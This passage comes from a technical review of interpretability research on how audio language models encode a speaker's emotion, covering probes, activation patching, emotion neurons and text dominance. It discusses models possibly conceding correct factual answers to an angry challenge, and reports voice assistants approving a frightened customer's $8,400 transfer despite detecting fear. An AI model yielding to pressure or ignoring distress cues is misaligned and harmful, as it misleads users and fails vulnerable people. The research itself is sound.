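The two Qwen models differ either way. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni also being trained to generate speech, which would reward keeping track of style. That is plausible, but the two also use different language models, so comparing this one pair can't isolate the cause.

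### From styles to emotions

Only two of the seven styles, "happy" and "sad", are plainly emotions, which seriously weakens the Expresso results as evidence for premise 1. With equal numbers of each style, a probe that recognised the other five perfectly and guessed at random between happy and sad would score 6/7, or 86 per cent, slightly more than any of the four models reached. A real probe is unlikely to behave this way, but the overall accuracy doesn't rule it out.

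Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used actual emotion labels in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*. They took recordings of the CREMA-D actors in five emotions (counting neutral) and had a speech synthesiser speak positive, negative and neutral sentences from Reddit in the same voices and tones. No actor appeared in both the training and test sets. Probes on the Whisper-type encoders of Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Audio-Flamingo-3 identified the emotion about 75 per cent of the time. By the last layer of the language model, this had fallen to 59 per cent in Qwen2-Audio and about 67 per cent in the other two. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy for the sentiment of the words rose from 69 to 81 per cent from the encoder to the last layer.

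So the same model preserved speaking style in one study but lost much of the emotion in the other, and nobody has established why. Whispering may be harder to lose than sadness, or the emotional wording of the Reddit sentences may have interfered.

The 75 per cent figure probably makes the encoders look slightly better than they are. Chen and colleagues screened their synthetic clips with an emotion recogniser built on Whisper, so clips were more likely to pass if a Whisper-type encoder could detect their emotion. In a sample of 150, the majority vote of three listeners matched the intended emotion only 64.6 per cent of the time. As with CREMA-D itself, a probe may be learning the emotion the actors intended rather than the one listeners hear.

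### Reading emotion through the model's own vocabulary

The model's first answer token depends on a single hidden state, the one at the answer position, so averages over a whole clip may miss what matters. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, looked at that position without training a probe at all. They took its hidden state h at each layer and applied the matrix W_U that normally turns the final hidden state into scores for words:

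p = softmax(W_U h).

This technique is called the logit lens. For an angry clip, a layer counts as correct if "angry" is more probable than the other four emotion words. The layer's information score is the share of clips for which it is correct. Because the method isn't trained on labels, it can't fit a false pattern to them as a flexible probe might.

Yang and colleagues tested DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio on 500 clips for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, emotion and language, and the kind of animal making a sound. For emotion, the prompt ended with "The speaker's emotion is". They summarised the scores across layers for each model and attribute as a "critical layer", the average layer number weighted by how far each layer's score rose above a threshold just over chance. Emotion had the latest critical layer of the four attributes in every model. In Qwen2-Audio, which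 has 32 layers, the critical layer was 29.9 for emotion and 24.4 for gender.

Emotion can be present in a layer before W_U reveals it, because W_U fits the final layer and earlier layers may hold the emotion in directions that correspond to no emotion word. Results from trained probes suggest that they do. Probing Qwen2-Audio's last position, Chen and colleagues got 24.6 per cent accuracy at layer 1, about what a probe would score by always answering "angry". Accuracy rose to 69.3 per cent at layer 9 and fell to 52.8 per cent at layer 32, so the emotion is present long before W_U can map it to a word, and some of it is lost by the last layer.

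*AudioLens* also separates clips that the models classified correctly from those they got wrong. For the correct ones, the information score generally rises with depth, and for the wrong ones it peaks in the middle and then falls. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the reading at the last layer is the model's answer, which is wrong for every clip in the second group. The peak in the middle is more informative, because it shows that for some of these clips the right word was ahead at an earlier layer but not at the last.

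To test how the emotion reaches the answer position, Yang and colleagues blocked that position's attention to the audio, so that it could draw only on the text tokens in between. Scores dropped noticeably in most cases, which means the position normally gets much of its information directly from the audio. But *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) reports that linear probes could also recover spoken commands, musical genres and kinds of sound from the prompt's text tokens, even when the model answered wrongly. The best accuracies for Qwen3-Omni were between 78 and 81 per cent. None of these properties is an emotion, but the result shows that information about the audio can be present at a text position without producing a correct answer.

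### Pain, pitch and loudness

Pain offers an unusual test because the speakers provide the labels. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people who held a hand in near-freezing or warm water while they read neutral sentences and rated their pain from 1 to 10. These ratings are evidence of what the speakers felt, which the labels of an emotion corpus can't provide.

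Seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-realtime, were given the neutral sentences and had to classify whether the speaker was in pain. Their accuracy was between 48 and 50 per cent, no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same models scored at least 89 per cent when speakers said the rating aloud, so they could handle the question itself.

Li and colleagues used the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Omni to detect pain in ten new speakers with 74.1 per cent accuracy, and to sort it into three levels of severity with 45.0 per cent accuracy (chance is 33.3). The detection figure comes from a small recurrent network, and a linear probe reached 68.8 per cent. A classifier given only 88 standard acoustic measurements reached 65.7 per cent for detection and 47.1 per cent for severity. This classifier had an advantage because its measurements were adjusted to each speaker,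 but these results suggest that the model's hidden states contain little information about pain beyond what ordinary acoustic features provide.

Accuracy was highest in the first layers of the audio encoder and declined steadily after them. By contrast, Koduru and colleagues found a late peak for speaking style in the same model. Pain in a read sentence is a faint signal, carried by loudness, pitch and the balance of high and low frequencies, and training an encoder mostly to recognise words does little to preserve it.

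A cue that survives to a model's last layers may still not help it answer. A probe on the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni could explain about half of the variation in pitch in new speakers. Yet when Li and colleagues played the model two versions of a recording with exaggerated differences in pitch and asked which was higher, it did no better than chance. Stronger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell which was higher but still failed to recognise pain.

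Other studies have also found that some cues fade inside the model while others remain but go unused. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if one property of a recording, such as its volume, increased or decreased over time. People were right 94.4 per cent of the time, and the best of five models was right 51.8 per cent of the time. Changes in volume and background noise could still be decoded through the language model, while other changes became steadily harder to decode. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) found that in Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe of the best layer was more accurate than the model's own answers on every task tested, including emotion.

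### Where emotion enters

Some emotion can be decoded from the first layer. Koduru and colleagues classified half their clips correctly from that layer, and Peng and Nuchged decoded emotion well above chance even from untrained encoders. This early accuracy reflects the sound itself more than anything the model has learned, so above-chance accuracy at an early layer is weak evidence that the model represents emotion as such.

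Emotion in acted speech is easiest to decode somewhere between the later layers of the encoder and the first layers of the language model, depending on the design. In Kimi-Audio, decoding accuracy peaked at 76.3 per cent in the first language model layer, slightly higher than in the encoder. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) describes a system whose adapter raised accuracy from 57.6 per cent on Whisper's averaged states to 66.8 per cent on the vectors passed to the language model. These results are good evidence for premise 1 at the audio positions, at least for voices as expressive as an actor's.

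It is less certain that the emotion is present at the answer position. In four of the seven emotion tests that Peng and Nuchged ran on held-out corpora, a late hidden state there contained 1.49 to 1.75 of the 2 bits needed to identify the emotion. In the other three (both tests of Phi-4 and one of Qwen2.5-Omni), the emotion was only weakly readable. For the milder frustration in VoxAffect, Luo and colleagues got balanced accuracies of 0.67 and 0.69 in the encoders of two models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 at the answer position. The 0.54 is no better than chance.

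Peng and Nuchged, Luo and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all prompted the model to name the speaker's tone or emotion, but nobody asks about it in the Canberra conversation. The hidden states at the audio positions don't depend on later text, because positions in the language model can't attend to later ones. But the information that reaches the answer position from the audio depends on the reply the model is about to give. Information about the speaker's anger might reach that position when the model is asked to describe the voice, but not when it is asked about a capital city. None of these studies probed the answer position while a model was answering a factual question, which is the measurement most needed for premise 1 in the case of concessions.

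## Whether changing that representation changes what the model says

Testing premise 2 of the argument, that the encoding of a speaker's emotion can influence the model's output, requires altering hidden states while the model runs. Researchers may replace a hidden state with one from another recording, add a vector to it, or switch off some of the neurons that help compute it. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers asked the model to name an emotion, so applying the results to the Canberra conversation takes a further argument.

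### Activation patching on a matched-content pair

Suppose an actor reads the same VESUS phrase once angrily and once neutrally, and the prompt asks Qwen2.5-Omni whether the speaker sounds angry or neutral. Peng and Nuchged patch such a pair of recordings in four steps.

1. Donor run: the model processes the angry recording, and the researcher saves its hidden state at the answer position in layer 26 of 28.
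2. Recipient run: the model processes the neutral recording with the same prompt, as usual, up to layer 26.
3. Patch: the saved state replaces the recipient's own state at the answer position. Every other position keeps its state from the neutral recording.
4. Measurement: the remaining layers run normally, and the researcher compares the log-odds of "angry" against "neutral" with those of an unpatched run.

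If m is the log-odds, the effect of the patch is

Δ = m(neutral clip, with h replaced by h_angry) − m(neutral clip).

On VESUS, patching from angry to neutral gave Qwen2.5-Omni an average Δ of 1.3, which multiplies the odds of "angry" by about 3.7. Patching from neutral to angry gave −1.3. The words and the speaker are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the shift. But the patch copies the whole state, including any trace of loudness or speaking rate, so it isolates emotion no better than the pair of recordings does.

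The answer position is convenient for patching because each run has exactly one. Audio positions are harder to patch because a longer clip produces more vectors, and the twelfth vector of one recording may fall in a different word from the twelfth of the other. The same problem arises with text, so *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches only pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens.

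Misalignment may also explain an asymmetry in one of Peng and Nuchged's controls, where they replaced the states at all positions in layer 26. If the clips were equally long, the later layers would receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so patching in the two directions would have equal and opposite average effects. For angry and neutral CREMA-D clips in Qwen2.5-Omni, the effects were +3.23 and −1.20. Peng and Nuchged attribute the difference in size to the number of states they replaced, but unequal clip lengths seem a more likely cause.

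A patch can also copy less than a whole hidden state. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses matched pairs of synthetic speech and allows patching of a single attention head or feed-forward block (the part of a layer that transforms each position separately).

### The comparison run, and where the audio arrives

The result of a patch depends on what the recipient run contains. In text models, researchers often create the recipient by corrupting the original prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways to do this, adding random noise to the vectors of key words and replacing those words with others. Replacement keeps the prompt ordinary and provides a natural wrong answer to compare with the right one in the log-odds. A matched-content pair has the same advantages, because both recordings are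 normal speech and "neutral" is an obvious alternative to "angry".

Chen and colleagues used silence instead in their causal tracing of DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral models. The donor run contained a real recording and the recipient run contained silence of the same length. They measured a recovery rate,

RR = (P_patched − P_silent) / (P_real − P_silent),

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If the real recording gives it 0.80, silence gives 0.25 and the patched run gives 0.69, the patch has recovered 80 per cent of the difference. Silence has no emotion, but it has no words either. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the patched state contains enough to name the emotion, and leaves open whether the model got it from the voice or the wording.

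Chen and colleagues first copied the states of all text tokens in one layer. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, recovery was almost zero in the early layers, then rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In the DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. Voxtral reached its maximum for emotion earlier than either family. When the researchers copied one position at a time, recovery was highest at the answer position in every model. This result is partly guaranteed, because after the last layer the answer depends only on the state at that position, and copying it there must recover everything. The depth at which recovery begins is therefore more informative.

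In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could already identify the emotion at the last position with 69 per cent accuracy at layer 9, well before the layers where patching the text positions recovered much. The two results come from different recordings and prompts, but they are compatible. After an early patch, later layers can still attend to the audio positions, which contain silence, and information from those positions may override the patched state. Emotion may therefore be readable at the answer position many layers before it is enough to determine the answer. Blocking attention to the audio positions, a method called attention knockout, would help to test this explanation.

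### Adding a direction and switching off neurons

Direction injection replaces the donor recording with an average. The researcher collects answer-position states for many angry and many neutral clips, and computes

d = μ_angry − μ_neutral,

where each μ is the mean state for one class. For a new clip, the intervention is

h ← h + αd.

At α = 1, the state moves by the average difference between angry and neutral clips. Every run uses the same vector, so the peculiarities of any one recording mostly average out.

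The direction d is called an "anger direction" because of the recordings used to compute it, but its effect may be different. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested directions of this kind in a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Injecting the anger direction produced only about a quarter as much anger in the generated voice as in real angry speech, as measured by an emotion classifier. The strongest competing emotion was happiness. Four random directions of the same length had almost no effect on emotion, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the result. Anger and happiness are both high in arousal, and the direction may well have captured arousal more than anger.

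Neuron deactivation removes something instead. Each feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and in these models a gate value g controls how much each one contributes. To deactivate a set of neurons, the researcher multiplies the gate values by a mask r,

g ← g ⊙ r,

where r is 0 for the chosen neurons and 1 for the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by 1 + α in place of 0 amplifies the neurons. If deactivation damages an ability, the model was relying on those neurons for it, at least in part. Amplification tests whether more activity in the same neurons is enough to shift the answer.

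### States that no recording would produce

All of these interventions can put a model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of some class fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Sometimes this does no harm, because later layers ignore the unusual part. In other cases it activates pathways that normal inputs never use, and the intervention may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism irrelevant to the model's normal behaviour.

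Direction injection carries this risk at high strengths. For angry and neutral CREMA-D clips in Qwen2.5-Omni, d is 19 per cent as long as a typical hidden state. At α = 8, the highest strength Peng and Nuchged tried, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the hidden state. Patching carries less of this risk because the donor state comes from a real recording, although the states at the other positions come from a different one.

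In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often interventions succeed by the wrong route. They planted hidden pathways in four text models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and could become active only under an intervention. On a task about pronouns, the altered states in wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural states than those in genuine successes did, so checking for unusually distant states would not reliably reveal wrong-route successes on that task.

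Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the text model inside Audio-Flamingo-3, the figure reached about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when they deliberately kept the search away from the genuine mechanism. These results are a reason to prefer small edits and real donor states, but they don't show that ordinary patching usually misleads.

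### Estimating patches with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. A sparse autoencoder for Qwen2.5-Omni, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, has 28,672 features, so testing each one would take 28,672 runs per clip. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which computes how quickly the output changes as each component changes. If a patch would change a component a by δ, the estimate is

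Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

where M is the output measure and ∇M is its gradient at a. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate along the whole path. When the rate changes, the leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a single number with gradient 0.2, second derivative 0.2 and δ = 3, attribution patching predicts a change of 0.6. Including the second-order term gives 1.5.

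Such errors are common. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patches in fourteen combinations of text model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching. Most of the error came from the way later layers responded to the change, so corrections that accounted only for the patched component helped little. Adding the second-order term usually reduced the error, for example from 20 to 8 per cent on one task with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In one small model, however, it more than doubled the error, because the change was too large to approximate in a single step.

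Peng and Nuchged used a refined form of attribution patching to estimate which features mattered, then edited those features directly. Errors in the estimates may have made them miss important features, but couldn't have created the effects they measured after the edits.

### Cues that models represent but underuse

Peng and Nuchged tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D, VESUS and IViE. IViE is a corpus of British speech, and they used three of its sentences, which 72 speakers read both as questions and as statements. They excluded CREMA-D for DeSTA2.5-Audio because that model had been trained on it, which left eleven combinations of model and corpus, or cells.

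Each cell where the model performs poorly gets one of three diagnoses. The cue counts as not perceived if a probe on the projector's output does no better than the same probe on an untrained network. It counts as misread if the audio path preserves it but the logit lens (reading a hidden state through the model's own vocabulary) can't recover the right category at the answer position. It counts as represented but underused if the lens can recover the category but the answers are still poor.

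"Falling short" requires a standard, so Peng and Nuchged compare three conditions. For the baseline, the model gets only the transcript. In the audio condition it gets the recording, and for the reference it gets the transcript with a written cue such as "(with anger)". The recovery is then

(audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline),

where each term is the share of clips the model classifies correctly, averaged over the emotions (or, for IViE, the share of questions that it recognises). In a supplementary test on the ESD corpus, Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 0.207, 0.680 and 0.991 in the baseline, audio and reference conditions, a recovery of 60 per cent.

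| Model | IViE (question or statement) | CREMA-D (emotion) | VESUS (emotion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4 | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30%, underused | 92%, close to reference | 43%, underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | excluded | 59%, underused |

Peng and Nuchged conclude that underuse is the dominant pattern because it appears in seven of the eleven cells, but it appears in only three of the seven cells for emotion. Phi-4 loses emotion information before it reaches the language model. On CREMA-D, a probe was 84 per cent accurate in the middle of Phi-4's encoder and 54 per cent after the projector.

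The other four cases of underuse concern questions and statements. In three of them, the evidence that the model represents the difference is fairly weak (0.23 to 0.41 bits out of 1, with wide margins of error). DeSTA2.5-Audio is the clearest example of underuse. Its hidden states separate questions from statements perfectly, but it answered "statement" for every recording.

Comparison with the reference condition probably overstates how much the models underuse emotion, because the written cue gives the intended emotion. CREMA-D listeners, choosing from six options, identified that emotion from the voice only 41 per cent of the time, so some of the gap between audio and reference may come from ambiguous acting. Peng and Nuchged treat the reference as a practical upper bound and acknowledge that a general tendency to rely on words over prosody would produce the same pattern.

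The interventions used two emotion contrasts, happy against sad and neutral against angry, for a total of eighteen cells. Direction injection moved the log-odds the expected way in every cell, by between 0.29 and 3.20 per unit of α. Patching also moved them the expected way in every cell. On VESUS, its effects were smallest in Phi-4, at 0.6 or less, and ranged from 3.3 to 5.2 in Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

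These shifts can change the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry CREMA-D clips classified as angry rose from 0.366 to 0.759 at α = 1, and to 1.000 at α = 2. Fifteen of the eighteen cells reached 1.000 at some strength. But a model that answered "angry" to everything would also score 1.000, and some neutral clips did switch to "angry". Injection adds the same vector to every clip, so it biases the model towards one answer and doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing the two emotions.

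An average can summarise a difference poorly, as one of the three exceptions shows. For questions and statements in DeSTA2.5-Audio, a patch from a real recording moved the log-odds by more than 7, while injection moved them by 0.29 per unit and never changed an answer.

Small sets of features had much the same effect as the full direction. Peng and Nuchged trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and found that between 33 and 102 features accounted for 95 per cent of the estimated influence on the answer. Editing only these features raised recognition of the target class to at least 0.99 in seventeen cells. The exception was Phi-4 on neutral and angry VESUS clips, where recognition rose from 0.09 to 0.78.

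### Emotion-sensitive neurons

Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They asked each model to classify clips from IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast and MELD (the television corpus), and kept the clips it got right. For every neuron and emotion e, they computed

P(e) = K(e) / T(e),

where T(e) is the number of token positions in clips with that emotion and K(e) is the number at which the neuron's gate value was positive.

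A neuron that is often active isn't necessarily specific to an emotion, so Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of ranking neurons. The two that worked best measure how much more active a neuron is for one emotion than for the others. Suppose a neuron is active at 40 per cent of positions for anger, 30 for sadness, 20 for happiness and 10 for neutral speech. Mean activation difference subtracts the average of all four from the figure for anger, which gives 15 points. Contrastive activation margin subtracts the second-highest figure, which gives 10. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons that scored highest on a given measure.

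They then deactivated or amplified the neurons for one emotion and tested the model on every emotion. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for neurons chosen by contrastive activation margin.

| Intervention and test clips | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deactivation, same emotion | −13.5 | −11.7 | −14.6 |
| Deactivation, other emotions | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
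| Amplification, same emotion | +2.7 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Amplification, other emotions | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Deactivating the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. The effect on other emotions is a better control, because it compares neurons that all passed the same kind of selection. For example, when neurons in Audio Flamingo 3 were chosen only by how often they were active, deactivating them lowered accuracy by about 35 points for both the matching emotion and the others, which means it disrupted the task in general.

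Amplification is much less impressive because it mostly redistributes the model's answers. The target emotion gains 2.7 points, but each of the others loses 0.6, and since every corpus has at least four others, the losses cancel most of the gain. The researcher also has to know which emotion to amplify. Zhao and colleagues tried three methods that don't require this, but the average gain was never more than about one point, and Kimi-Audio got slightly worse.

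The selected neurons clustered in the first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22 of 28, with few in layers 15 to 18. They usefully complement Peng and Nuchged's edits, which were all near the end of the network. However, none of the three corpora has matched content across emotions, so some of these neurons may respond to the wording.

### Other languages, and faces

In a follow-up, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), Zhao, Koehn and colleagues selected neurons separately in eight languages. For most pairs of languages, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons selected in either language were selected in both. They also selected a combined set using evidence from all eight languages. In most models, deactivating this set had more emotion-specific effects than deactivating a single-language set, including on four languages not used in the selection.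 In Kimi-Audio, the effect on the matching emotion exceeded the effect on other emotions by 17.6 points with the combined set, compared with 13.7 points with the best single-language set. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the combined set had almost no advantage. The recordings for each language came from a single corpus, so differences in acting style or recording conditions could explain some of the apparent differences between languages.

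Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, used photographs of facial expressions to select neurons, then deactivated them while the model classified emotion in speech. In three models, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points for the emotion the neurons were selected for and rose by about 1 point for the others. The drops were 57 to 78 per cent as large as those from deactivating neurons selected with speech. Photographs contain no spoken words, so wording can't fully explain the neurons' effects. They also contain no voice, which suggests that many of the neurons represent a general category such as "angry" more than the sound of an angry speaker.

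### Perceived emotion or a finished label

A model's answer may already be determined by layer 26 of 28. A patch from the angry recording at that layer could then transfer the answer "angry" without any information about how the speaker sounded.

The arithmetic of the last layer makes this a serious problem. There, the log-odds of "angry" against "neutral" are (u_angry − u_neutral) · h, leaving aside the final rescaling. A patch at the answer position therefore changes them by

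(u_angry − u_neutral) · (h_donor − h_recipient) = m(donor) − m(recipient),

which is just the difference between the model's ordinary outputs for the two recordings. Patching in both directions must give equal and opposite results. The effect of direction injection is also fixed in advance: its slope equals the difference in average log-odds between angry and neutral clips. Any model that leans even slightly towards "angry" when the voice is angry would pass both tests.

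Peng and Nuchged intervened a few layers earlier than this, in layer 26 of 28 for two models, 25 of 32 for Phi-4 and 29 of 32 for DeSTA2.5-Audio. Some computation remains after those layers, so their results aren't true by definition, but the uniformly correct signs are much less surprising than they look. Their control intervention in layer 1 had no effect, but this doesn't strengthen the result, because the answer position can have received little information from the audio that early in the network.

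Their own feature rankings strengthen the objection. Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 each have a feature that is among the three most influential for all five contrasts, including question against statement. Such a feature can't be specific to anger. It could represent some general property of the voice, or help the model choose between whichever two words the prompt offers.

The neuron experiments are less vulnerable to the simplest version of this objection. Zhao and colleagues asked the model for an option number and shuffled the numbers for each clip, so the neurons can't just promote the word "angry" or a particular number. But the neurons could still represent the conclusion that the right option is anger. This is hard to rule out because they were selected only from correctly classified clips, where the voice's emotion always matches the model's conclusion. Including angry clips that the model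 classified as neutral would separate the two. In the study of faces, Zhao and colleagues also caution that neurons near the output may partly encode the choice of an answer.

Patching only the audio positions would be a stronger test. If the recording comes before the question in the prompt, the hidden states at those positions can't contain an answer to the question. Any effect on the label would then have to come from how the model represented the recording.

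### An emotion label is not an answer to a question

The patching and neuron experiments on audio language models above all measured classification, mostly of emotion. The same edits might not change the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Yes", which is the relevant measure for the Canberra conversation. Peng and Nuchged also computed d from states at the end of a question about the speaker's tone, and the model's states may never differ in a similar way when it is about to answer a question about geography.

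Models that generate speech provide a slightly broader test, since researchers can also measure how the reply sounds. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, emotion directions changed both the tone of the generated voice and its word error rate. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) extends the neuron method to voice conversion, where the model repeats an utterance in a different emotion. Both papers still target emotion, and a reply can sound angrier without giving a different answer to a factual question.

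## When the words and the voice disagree

If someone says "I'm happy" in a miserable voice, an audio language model asked to name the emotion usually follows the words. Text dominance is this tendency to follow the words when they and the voice point to different answers. It differs from deafness to the voice, in which the voice doesn't affect the answer even when the words favour none. For example, most of the models that Li and colleagues tested on detecting pain answered "no pain" for almost every clip, even though no wording competed with the voice.

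Suppose the odds of a model answering "sad" rather than "happy" start out even, a sad voice raises the log-odds by 1, and the words "I'm happy" lower them by 4. When the voice is sad, the model answers "sad" 73 per cent of the time if the words are neutral, but only 5 per cent if they are "I'm happy". A model unaffected by the voice would answer "sad" 50 per cent of the time with neutral words and 2 per cent with "I'm happy". Both models nearly always answer "happy" when the words and voice conflict, so a test also needs recordings with neutral words to distinguish them.

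Text dominance bears on premise 3, that an emotional voice makes a model concede more often. If words reliably override the voice, an angry "are you sure?" should rarely change an answer that a calm one doesn't. That would be desirable for a question about a capital city. But "are you sure?" doesn't contradict an angry voice the way "I'm happy" contradicts a sad one, and in the VoxAffect experiments the voice did have an effect when the words agreed with it. Conflict tests may therefore underestimate the effect of anger in the Canberra conversation.

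Peng and colleagues estimated how much the voice matters in ordinary benchmarks, which aren't designed to make the words and the voice conflict. They compared models' accuracy on each original recording with their accuracy on a synthetic reading of its transcript. On questions about the recording as a whole, including the speaker's emotion, accuracy was higher with the original recording, by an average of 9.8 percentage points for 19 open models and by 27.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that can usually be answered from a transcript, the average difference was near zero. This is consistent with the voice having little effect on factual answers, although the average could also be near zero because some recordings helped and others hurt.

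### Conflicts within a recording

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion, in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* They tested six models, one of which accepts only text. The table shows the range of accuracy for the other five when given only audio, next to the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

| Words in the recording | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Most common emotion (%) |
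| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 3,428 | 16.5–34.9 | 16.9 |
| Same emotion as the voice | 3,155 | 30.7–42.4 | 26.5 |
| Conflict with the voice | 381 | 35.8–38.5 | 39.0 |
| None (laughs, sighs) | 975 | 15.7–22.7 | 32.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that words influence the models' answers more than the voice does, but a failure to detect emotion in the voice could explain much of this result. The models often answered "neutral" when the words were neutral, and they also did so for laughs and sighs, which contain no words. When the words and voice conflicted, in sarcastic lines from television shows, the models mostly chose "ridicule" or "frustration", so they seem to have recognised the sarcasm without identifying the particular emotion.

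The clearest sign of text dominance in LISTEN comes from adding a written transcript to the neutral recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent, though the sound was the same and the transcript contained no emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 41.7 per cent, so not every model shows this effect.

VoxParadox, from *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), is a more direct test. It uses 2,000 synthetic recordings in which the speaker's words misdescribe the voice. A speaker who sounds elderly might claim to be a child, or one who sounds sad might claim to be happy. The benchmark has ten tasks with 200 items each, and every question offers both the true answer and the one the words suggest.

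Across twelve models, 15.33 per cent of answers matched the voice and 64.34 per cent matched the words. Random guessing would have matched the voice more often, about 27.5 per cent of the time, because nine of the tasks have four options and the tenth has two. On the emotion task, ten of the twelve models scored 14 per cent or less, but Kimi-Audio reached 79 per cent, so a model can follow the voice under these conditions.

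Pang and colleagues also played the recordings backwards to seven of the models, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves much of the voice. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6 to 43.9 per cent. Removing the misleading words could alone have raised its accuracy to chance, but the rest of the increase suggests the model could use the voice when the words were unintelligible.

One objection is that a model isn't always wrong to follow the words. "How does the speaker feel?" is a question about the person, and what people say about their feelings is evidence. The objection is weaker when the question is about the sound itself, as when a speaker says their voice is rising while it is falling.

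Further training reduces text dominance a lot. Pang and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 access to several layers of its audio encoder, weighted according to the question, and trained it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones. On VoxParadox, which was not in the training data, the model's agreement with the misleading words fell from 68.5 to 22.6 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 17.4 to 65.2 per cent.

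### Detecting distress and acting on it

In the tests so far, models were asked about the voice. In practice, a voice assistant more often has to decide what to do without being told that the speaker's tone matters. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial systems on such decisions: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Qwen3.5-Omni.

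In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who tearfully insists that everything is fine. In another, it plays a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer, which the customer authorises in a frightened voice. In the third, it plays a recruiter, and the caller sarcastically agrees to volunteer. Each scenario also has a version in which the person says the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. The systems ended the call, approved the transfer or enrolled the volunteer in 119 of 120 runs, regardless of the tone of voice.

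Bartelds and colleagues then played the opening clips and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems applied the matching label far more often to the emotional clips than to the calm or sincere ones, and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus was right in every run. The fourth, Flash, called both the frightened and the calm clip frightened every time. So three systems could detect the cues but did not use them when making decisions, while Flash may have decided as it did because it could not tell the voices apart.

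Telling the systems to consider the voice helped more in some cases than in others. When the prompt told the bank officer not to approve a transfer based on the words alone if the customer sounded under pressure, the systems escalated the frightened call in 15 of 20 runs. With a similar instruction, the dispatcher stayed on the line in only 1 of 20 runs. These results come from repeated runs on a few synthetic clips, so they are stronger evidence about these calls than about how often such failures happen.

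Mangla (2026) ran a much broader test for *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, with 28 systems and 183 scenarios. The caller's words stay fixed within a scenario while the sound changes, and with it the correct action. Systems might act differently on a recording simply because of transcription errors, so Mangla compares each one with a cascade that transcribes the call first:

gain = (audio score − transcript score) for the system − (audio score − transcript score) for the cascade.

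Of the 23 systems that could also work from a transcript, 11 had a gain reliably above zero. The 23 included seven real-time agents, only one of which had such a gain.

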